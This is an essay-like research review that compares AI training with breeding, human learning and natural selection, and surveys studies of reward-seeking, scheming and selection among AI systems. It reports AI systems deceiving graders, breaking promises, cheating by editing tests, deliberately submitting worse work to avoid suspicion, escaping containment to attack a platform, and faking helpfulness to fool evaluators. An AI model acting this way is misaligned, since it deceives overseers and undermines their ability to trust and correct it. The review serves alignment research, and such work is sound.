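Unlike natural selection, breeding has the advantage that someone chooses what to select for. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that behaved well around them, and most dogs now live safely with families. According to AI Impacts, Christiano thinks that if we tried, we could breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans and also friendly and docile. If AI training is like breeding, developers who select for good behaviour should mostly get it, with some unwelcome side effects. Breeders who selected bulldogs and pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems.

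Nobody has bred an animal smarter than humans, so Christiano's claim is a forecast. Dogs are also a favourable case, because wolves already lived in cooperative groups and could never outwit their breeders. It isn't clear that a dog's affection would be a good goal for something very powerful. A dog loves whoever feeds it and plays with it, and a vastly cleverer dog might prefer to create better owners. In two ways, though, developers are better placed than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Developers can also explain to a model what they want, which breeders could not do with wolves.

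Pope prefers to compare training with what people learn in a single life. Brains and networks both start without knowledge, adjust many connections a little at a time, and learn partly by prediction and partly from reward. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discussed shard theory, an approach to AI safety built on this comparison, and whether a very capable AI would pursue one goal ruthlessly or have a mixture of desires that different situations bring out. The comparison also changes what we can infer from the human case. A person who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it while growing up, rather than finishing their learning in ancient Africa and then encountering the modern world. People today and people 100,000 years ago are more like two networks with the same design and different training data, which would unsurprisingly end up with different goals.

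If the comparison holds, an AI system will value the kinds of things that came before reward in its own training, so its training data is a better guide to its values than human prehistory. The online discussion *one very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that people don't value whatever would bring them the most reward over their lives, just as they don't value whatever would maximize their fitness. For example, most people know that some drugs are intensely pleasurable but don't want to try them. The discussion predicts a similar gap in AI systems between what they value and what would score best in training.

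Learning also continues after childhood, so defenders of the pessimistic view can use the comparison themselves. Someone who knew every pleasure and pain that humans were born with 100,000 years ago would still have had trouble foreseeing video games, astrology or drugs that people take to suppress their own appetite. An AI system that kept learning after its release, and kept finding new options, could surprise its developers in the same way. How much this matters depends on how closely the developers supervise and correct the system, which nobody did for early humans.

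Training an AI differs from raising a child in who controls the reward. Humiliating a rival can feel good, and parents who want a kind child can't remove that feeling. They can only counter it with other rewards. Developers can decide what earns a reward, so in this respect they are more like breeders than parents. But most children inherit sympathy, which helps parents, and developers don't have that help.

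The last comparison in the table seems the most hopeful at first. Genes can't perceive or plan and brains can, yet animals' brains mostly lead them to do things that spread their genes. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how this might come about. Each of their creatures inherited one network that chose actions and another that rated situations as good or bad, and it learned to act in ways that led to highly rated situations. Creatures that inherited a high rating for being near predators got better at running towards them and died. After many generations of such deaths, the survivors had inherited ratings that made learning useful.

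People who compare AI training to natural selection usually draw two warnings from the comparison. The first, which is reasonable, is that selection produced many separate motives, for food, mates, safety and the care of offspring, instead of one master goal, so developers may need separate methods for separate dangers. The second is that selection produced workable motives only through an enormous number of failures, which AI developers can't risk. This one doesn't follow, because selection solves every problem by trial and error, including problems that an engineer would find easy. The number of failures therefore doesn't show how hard the problem would be for someone who could think about it.

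A more serious difference is whether the process can continue after a failure. An animal with disastrous motives usually dies without wiping out its species, and its rivals' genes are passed on. If a very powerful AI system had disastrous motives, its developers might not get the chance to build a better one.

These comparisons were more useful before there were capable AI systems to study. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with casualty estimates for wars. Most wars have caused fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about a war that hasn't begun. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine that way, because even poor reports from the front are better evidence.

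## What goals training has been observed to produce

Researchers can now study what training produces by changing a trained system's situation and watching what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two simple cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned instead to run rightwards through the level. A program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

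Both systems acquired proxy goals, as squirrels and humans did, and neither could have represented the fact that it was being scored. A large language model's training data includes text about training, tests and graders, so the model might aim at the score itself. As long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is doing so.

### Different motives, same reward

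*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines the main arguments about what AI systems will want into one framework. It treats a network as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that affect its behaviour. Under this framework, a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. For example, if a robot earns reward for grabbing rubbish, reinforcement learning strengthens a circuit that makes it grab any rubbish in front of it. A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the system expects to lead to a particular result.

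Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to an agent that learns to write code. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from a reward model, a second network that imitates people's judgements. Reward strengthens the motives that led to it, and those motives then guide the agent after release. The chain of causes therefore runs from the agent's actions to test results and scores, then to reward, then to influence after release, and then to whatever the agent brings about with that influence.

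Suppose a task is scored by ten tests, worth one point each, and a reward model that gives up to five points. One of the tests is faulty and fails correct code, and one of the reward model's points is for sounding confident. An agent that only wants to write good software might pass nine tests and get four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. Other agents could get all 15 points for very different reasons.

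An agent might want the reward itself, or something close to it in the causal chain, and write whatever the tests and the reward model favour. Mallen and Shlegeris call such systems fitness-seekers, a term that also covers systems that want influence after release for its own sake. Developers could distinguish the two by honestly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will retrain it afterwards. An agent that wants influence should refuse, because it wants them to release it unchanged.

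Another agent might have a goal that extends beyond its release, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It needs influence to do this, so it pursues high scores to gain it. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a schemer. Many researchers fear schemers most because they would probably seek power once people relied on them, since power helps with almost any long-term goal.

An agent could also get 15 points with several narrow drives, such as one to pass valid tests, one to pass faulty tests and one to sound confident. Some drives may be active only in certain situations. Anthropic researchers, for instance, produced a model that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Humans are most like an agent with several narrow drives, since they have separate desires for things like admiration, sweet food and love.

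Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the system is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to write code that passes the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file but not the reward that training uses, editing the file doesn't strengthen the motive.

### Why the starting point matters

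When several motives earn the same reward, training doesn't favour one over another, so the outcome depends on which tendencies the model started with. Suppose that when reinforcement learning starts, a set of habits drives 90 per cent of a model's answers and reward-seeking drives 1 per cent. If both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 90 to 1. If reward-seeking earns slightly more, so that each update raises its odds against the habits by 1 per cent, it catches up after about 450 updates, and a shorter training run would end with the habits still ahead.

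Much of a model's starting point for reinforcement learning comes from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still strongly affects how current models behave. Many models probably never learn ways of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never try them during training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate how a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect the result, and calls one such effect "rich-get-richer dynamics".

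A network may need fewer weights to represent one goal that applies everywhere than to represent many narrow drives, which would favour both reward-seeking and scheming. Far more long-term goals lead to scheming than there are versions of reward-seeking. This might favour scheming, but one reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless we know which ones networks tend to learn. Reward-seeking takes less reasoning than scheming, because the system needn't work out how a high score serves a distant goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer must be ready to give up reward whenever there is a better way to reach its goal. If training never exercises that readiness, it may fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

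Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so the model can predict any of the three outcomes, depending on what is assumed about the starting point. The economists' models of why people like status have the same weakness. This model is more useful for working out what each motive would lead to than for predicting which motive a system will have.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model omits several factors. Companies test systems before release and retrain those that behave badly, which works against systems that openly pursue reward but might let a competent schemer through. The order of events in training may also matter. If a grader catches a system cheating early, the system may never try again, even where a subtler trick would be rewarded. AI systems may also one day do so much of the design of their successors that the model no longer applies. Another reader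 pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about its own goals and may change them.

### How a habit spreads without anyone rewarding it

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, state exactly how a trait can spread by going along with reward. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of a particular answer, and let s measure how much of some trait that answer shows. If the same answer always gets the same value of s, then

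change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. A training step makes those answers 1.15 times as likely and all other answers 0.9 times as likely. The share that agrees rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46, so the covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.46 − 0.4 = 0.06.

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which also describes Sotala's moths. The light version of the gene left 1.125 times the average number of copies, so its share rose from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent. The equation follows from the definition of an average and holds whenever some things become more common and others less, whatever the cause, so the match between training and selection is less remarkable than it looks.

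Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. The questions came with hints, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across different versions of the training, the hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong.

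A random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that can't do the sum gains by copying a hint that is right half the time. The model kept copying hints where this no longer helped, much as the human taste for sweetness has persisted where it no longer helps. The model was small, with about half a billion weights, and one that was good at arithmetic would have gained less from the hints.

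Soubki and colleagues compare habits such as following hints to the male widowbird's long tail, which they say accompanies success without causing it. The tail is a poor example, because males attracted more mates when Malte Andersson lengthened their tails. Following hints also contributed to success, because it helped the model earn reward during training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

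Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models aim for a high score. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further rather than by stating the grader's preferences in its instructions, because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

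Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

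Højmark and colleagues found it important to set the grader against another party. In an early trial, they took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law favored a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership wanted the same style.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through training. These checkpoints came from a run that trained o3 for capability and had no safety training, so they are not the model that the public used. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and completing a coding job. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

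| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In an example that Højmark and colleagues chose, a copy from late in training recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and mark an unfinished job as failed. It then made the promise and broke it, and described this in its reasoning as deception.

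The late checkpoint already broke promises about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so reading them didn't cause that behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9 per cent. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both mentioned honesty so often. The main result is therefore that the gap between the copies grew during training. It also grew in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in reports to a regulator.

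Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set those other parties against one another, the results changed much less over training, so later checkpoints were probably not just better at absorbing documents. But the increase was clear on only two of the four main kinds of task, and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

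The method did fairly well in a test where the right answer was known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They blame that version's training rather than the method, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but the method may also be less reliable outside short tasks.

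They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents said that the grader preferred one way of writing code that builds a list and that another party preferred a different way. Swapping the two preferences shifted the ordinary model's choices towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. None of the documents mentioned the cheating, so the model seems to have learned something broader than a single trick. In the same comparison, the shift for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rose only from 2 points to 15. These figures come from short tasks and one feature of coding style. The increases are more reliable than the starting levels, because the documents about the grader may have been more convincing than the others.

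vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the documents to work. Still, their own evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. The result for Olmo is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

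Højmark and colleagues summarise other evidence from newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they weakened the representation's effect, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This evidence is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on teaching the model false beliefs or trusting what it writes about its reasons.

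### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

A narrow habit helps only in tasks like those where a system learned it, but a system that works out what the grader wants can do so in new tasks too. *Physics of RL* (2026) models this difference mathematically. In the model, the system approaches each attempt at a task either by reasoning about reward or by relying on a local habit. It gets better at each approach with practice, and either can eventually earn a perfect score. Practice on one task also helps somewhat with similar tasks.

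Training on a single task can favor reward-seeking because it scores better from the start or because the system gets good at it faster. With many tasks, the outcome also depends on how well each approach carries over from one task to another. Suppose a company divides 10,000 practice attempts evenly among the tasks. A habit that works in only one task is practiced 1,000 times if there are ten tasks but only ten times if there are 1,000, while an approach that carries over perfectly benefits from all 10,000 attempts in either case.

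In the essay's model, reward-seeking can start out rare and still take over if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied training must be, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a more general framework, later developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Most arguments about how traits spread have so far been qualitative, and measurements would let researchers compare and test them.

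The essay's conclusion assumes that reward-seeking scores better on average and carries over at least as well as local habits do. It also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, an assumption its author calls probably unrealistic. The essay proposes testing such assumptions on language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity.

A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, yet it isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of the wish to do what the user asks. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies over narrow habits, but it should favour pleasing the grader over serving the user only when the two conflict. How often they conflict depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing. The o3 results can't show whether varied training encourages reward-seeking, because Højmark and colleagues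 compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

### Whether good and bad behaviour carries over

Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues showing that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to misbehave in other situations. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the job properly.

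Developers can partly prevent this by changing the training instructions to allow the behaviour the grader rewards. The model can then earn the same reward without disobeying anyone. This matters for understanding motives because similar behaviour can teach a model different things depending on what people have told it. But the method doesn't always work, and it can still leave a model with bad habits.

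Good behaviour can also carry over. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut a model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but it taught the model less, because the improvement did not extend to separate audits.

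OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour across several tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with gpt-oss-20b. The model also improved on subjects outside its training, and its behaviour worsened less when prompts pushed it to adopt a bad persona. Results for other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien think this is mainly because their training data wasn't good enough for those models and newer models had less room to improve.

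One research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 dispositions and measured the side effects on the others. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, compares the results with predictions from the group and from outsiders. The best predictions had a rank correlation with the results of between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on how missing entries are scored. A score of zero would mean the predictions carried no information, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. People could foresee some side effects but missed most of the pattern.

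### Which lessons from evolution hold up

Humans never came to want inclusive fitness, even after they understood it. The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, changed its behaviour to suit whatever it believed the grader rewarded. If a man pursued reproduction in the same way, he would sell the watch he wore to show his status as soon as he learned that modest men had more surviving children.

The human case therefore doesn't rule out that training can make a system care about what the training selects for. The two cases probably differ because a language model can know what a grader is before reinforcement learning starts, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness.

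This isn't reassuring for developers, because they didn't want a system that cares about its score either. The experiments support the more modest claims in the argument from evolution, which are that systems acquire motives nobody intended and that different motives can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. The small model that followed wrong hints fits the comparison with sweetness well.

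The experiments give less support to the claim that nobody can foresee what a system will want. Researchers had described reward-seeking as a likely result of training years before Højmark and colleagues measured it, and they had also predicted flattery. However, the poor predictions about the 24 dispositions are some evidence for the claim. It seems easier to predict a general kind of motive than how training one disposition will affect another.

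A fixed proxy and a wish for reward also fail in different circumstances. A taste for sweetness causes trouble once ice cream is available, and learning about nutrition doesn't remove the taste. A reward-seeker adjusts its behavior as soon as its beliefs about the grader change, so it may behave well wherever it expects a competent grader to check its work. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such systems more controllable in this sense. They fail when the grader is absent or mistaken, or when they can take control of the grading. The experiments mostly used short coding tasks, so they can't show how much harm a far more capable system would do in those cases.

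Reward-seeking also makes good behaviour in a test less informative. By the theory of honest signals, good behaviour is evidence of good motives only if a system with bad motives would lose something by imitating it. A reward-seeker loses nothing by behaving well when good behaviour earns the reward. A genuine offer of reward for doing harm is a better test, because a reward-seeker has to give up the reward to pass. But a system that wants influence after release would turn the offer down and look trustworthy. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep discarding the reward-seekers they notice may select for systems that want such influence.

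## When AI systems themselves are copied and selected

Developers who discard some AI systems and build on others are selecting among whole systems, as a breeder selects among dogs. This changes how common each kind of system is in the population, whereas training changes the weights inside one network. Some researchers think that natural selection literally applies to AI systems in this way, and isn't just an analogy for training.

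### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. None of these conditions requires DNA, so languages and car designs could meet them too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure, people stopped using it, and Microsoft turned to a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

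Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies adapt models to different purposes, so the systems vary. Developers modify old systems or reuse their designs and training data, so new systems resemble earlier ones. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

Conditions this easy to meet don't reveal much about what will evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from marginal cases of natural selection to full ones. In a full case, copying is accurate but not perfect, most changes are small, and success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Marginal cases include an empire that grows by conquest, which has no distinct offspring, and a computer virus that spreads without mutating.

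The AI market only partly resembles evolution by natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a new model has many "parents" and no single line of descent. Engineers can also partly predict what a change will do, so they redesign large parts of a system at once. A developer who picks the best of several versions of one model is more like a breeder, because the versions share a clear parent and a person decides which to keep.

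An agent that copied itself onto other computers without permission would control its own reproduction, as wild animals do. But digital copying is almost perfect, and selection cannot act on identical agents. For selection to act, the agents would also have to change in ways that their copies inherited, for instance by altering their weights or instructions.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

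Hendrycks's premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition may make natural selection the dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here describes what a system does, whatever it intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This behaviour spreads even though lions know nothing about genes.

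Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If it does so only when that is profitable, its owner makes more money and other companies copy the agent. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily do without. Some developers may build more considerate systems, but Hendrycks expects less considerate ones to outcompete them.

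He also sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection here. A manager who would lose customers by choosing the safest agent isn't really free to choose it, so competition shapes the decision more than the manager's values do. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection.

The weakest part of the argument is its very broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no concept of a person. A mechanical loom would be selfish by that definition, so the premise that selection favours selfishness means little more than that things which spread tend to displace others. The conclusion that AI systems will deceive people and seek power requires showing that those behaviours in particular lead to more copies.

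### Domesticated and wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions can hold whether or not anyone chooses which individuals reproduce, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has produced mostly gentle dogs.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domestication doesn't make them safe. Breeders have made some dogs aggressive, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

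Competition can also make products safer if customers and regulators punish companies for dangerous ones. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously, and that some users complain chatbots have become so safe they are boring.

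These examples show that fierce competition needn't produce selfish systems, but they depend on people noticing the harm. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company may never find out that its agent is quietly breaking the law to save money, and the company profits in the meantime. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which also applies to developers. Hendrycks points out that people may adopt a system that only appears useful.

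Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. For natural selection to produce them, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but much of the danger remains, because selfish aims could arise in training and then spread if selection among finished systems failed to remove them.

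The two sides agree about AI systems that "go feral". If such systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of relying on blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but not necessarily safer for people, who would no longer do the planning.

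### A line of copies in an uncertain world

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with this incident. OpenAI failed to contain the agents, but they didn't become feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because OpenAI still decided which models to build and release. Brennan and colleagues ask what such decisions favour when finishing a task conflicts with a rule of conduct.

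They imagine a line of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either does the task or follows the rule. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for all copies. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. Suppose the environment rewards doing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in 20 per cent.

A copy that always does the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies in the first generation that rewards conduct, which on average is the fifth. A line survives only if it divides its copies. If a share f does the task, the line grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth per generation is therefore

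m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

This is highest when f is 0.8, which divides the copies in the same proportion as the rewards. The last column below assumes that m is 2 and that exactly two of ten generations reward conduct.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that one copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation | Size after ten generations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
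| 90% | 74% | 0.58m | 4.4 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.61m | 6.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50m | 1.0 |

The line that always does the task still leaves the most copies on average, 0.8m per copy in each generation, against 0.68m for the 80/20 line. That average depends on unbroken runs of generations that don't reward conduct, which become less likely the longer they last. The chance of a run of ten is only about 11 per cent.

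Dividing the copies helps because they all face the same risk. If each copy succeeded or failed independently, 80 per cent of those that did the task would succeed in every generation, and a line that always did the task would grow fastest. If all copies share the risk in half of the generations, a line grows fastest when 88 per cent of its copies do the task.

None of the copies needs to want to protect the line. The ultimate explanation for the 80/20 split is the growth of the line, and the proximate cause could be as simple as a random choice in each copy. The split isn't especially ethical, since it depends on what the environment rewards. If people never reward the task in some situation, the fastest-growing line never does it there.

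### How task-only training undoes good conduct

Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that learns by counting. In their simplest version, its probability of doing the task in a given situation is

(1 + times the task earned the reward) / (2 + times the situation arose)

Suppose an assistant has received 100 requests to share a confidential document, and people rewarded it each time for refusing. Its probability of sharing the document is now 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Its developers then train it with an automatic scorer that checks only whether it completed the task. After 100 more requests, the probability rises to one-half.

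The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one copy's decision at each request, a violation is more likely than not within 12 requests. After 1,000 good experiences instead of 100, the probability takes 1,000 task-only requests to reach one-half, but a violation is more likely than not within 37, only about three times as many as before. An agent that forgets is even more vulnerable. If each new experience moves its probability a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the probability reaches one-half within seven requests, however long people trained the agent beforehand.

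Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward. When these networks kept training on their whole history, they broke the rules 12 per cent of the time after about 21 task-only exposures per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after 3.5 exposures.

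Networks that used reinforcement learning moved towards always taking whichever action earned the reward more often, instead of learning to match the rewards. That is best for a single copy but eventually fatal for its line. So even if the theorem is right about competing lines of copies, the usual training of language models needn't produce the mixture of actions that would help a line survive.

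The model also leaves out much of what happened at OpenAI. An independent investigation found that much of the real agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with their grader, but the model's agents can't tamper with theirs. They also can't ask for clarification, and they learn what people reward, which may not be what people should want.

### When helping people leads to more copies

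A company can usually restore a failed AI system from a stored copy. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give restoration as the reason selection might favour systems that help people.

In the model, a "self-directed" copy spends all its resources on replication and leaves m copies in a normal generation. An "aligned" copy spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people, so it leaves m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits every copy at once, and the copies then need people to restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities, 2s − 1, is r, which measures how well people direct their help toward aligned copies.

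If r is zero, selection never favours alignment. Aligned systems may make people richer and better able to maintain AI systems, but this benefits self-directed competitors just as much. At the other extreme, people might also reward copies in normal times with extra resources, worth a fraction B of m. The theorem says that selection favours full alignment if people target aligned copies at all and

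rB ≥ c

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness. If helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources and s is 0.9, then r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least an eighth of m.

Alignment can survive without such rewards as a form of insurance. Let a be the system's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share of aligned copies that grows fastest is then

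p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is more than one. Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent. If people never restore the wrong copies and the system can't restore itself, the best share is 20 per cent. If s falls to 0.95, the share drops to about 15 per cent, and below about 0.86 it is zero. Even with perfect targeting, the share is zero once the system can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

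Selection may also erode the conditions that favour alignment. If the number of AI systems grows while people's capacity to restore them stays fixed, each system has less to gain from earning people's help. People also have to put in effort to find out which systems deserve restoring, while everyone shares the benefits, so they may stop checking. And selection may favour a share of aligned copies that is too small for the human population to survive.

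The insurance argument assumes that copies act independently. If copies with the same weights all act alike, a line can't insure itself by mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour, and selection favours either full alignment or none, unless the two do equally well. Nobody has measured the probabilities and losses well, so Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

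### Display and status among AI agents

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when people punish systems that seem self-directed by restricting how much they replicate. A system can respond by really helping people. It can also pay to look helpful while remaining self-directed, which they call display, or pay to replicate where people can't restrict it. In their example, helping costs 10 per cent of a system's offspring, display 15 per cent and escape 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the helpful systems and 10 per cent of the openly self-directed ones, but display always fools them. The table gives the offspring of each type as a fraction of m:

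| Penalty (share of offspring lost) | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, impostors that rely on display do best, even though display takes more resources than helping, because evaluators never punish them but sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake. More accurate evaluation would help more than harsher penalties. If evaluators made mistakes only 5 per cent of the time, helpful systems would do best at any penalty above about 11 per cent.

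In this model AI systems display to people. Selection would favour seeking status among other AI agents only if an agent's status affected how many copies were made of it. That could happen if agents gave work to other agents based on reputation, and companies made more copies of the agents that got the most work. Anything that raised an agent's reputation would then tend to spread, including tricks that didn't make the agent more useful.

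Costly signalling would also require that agents couldn't easily check one another's abilities, and that a weak agent would lose more by faking ability than it gained. Developers can test an agent on sample tasks, so they need displays less than a peahen does. Agents from rival companies might not be able to inspect each other. One of them could show its ability by solving a hard problem for free, if a weaker agent would need much more computing power to solve it.

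Even an agent that competed for rank might want it only as a means to something else. In the economists' models, a taste for status helped our ancestors because they couldn't trace how status affected their reproduction. An agent that can read the rules for assigning work needs such a taste much less.

Lo and Zhao's result about display is a theorem, and the networks that Brennan and colleagues trained had no other agents to impress, so neither tests whether AI agents seek status. The investigation of the OpenAI incident found agents helping others at no benefit to themselves. Such help might earn a person prestige, but it isn't evidence that the agents wanted prestige. An experiment could let agents spend computing power to raise their place in a public ranking that determined who got work, and then tell them that the ranking no longer affected who got work. Agents that wanted rank only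 for the work should stop spending computing power on it, while agents that wanted rank for its own sake should continue.
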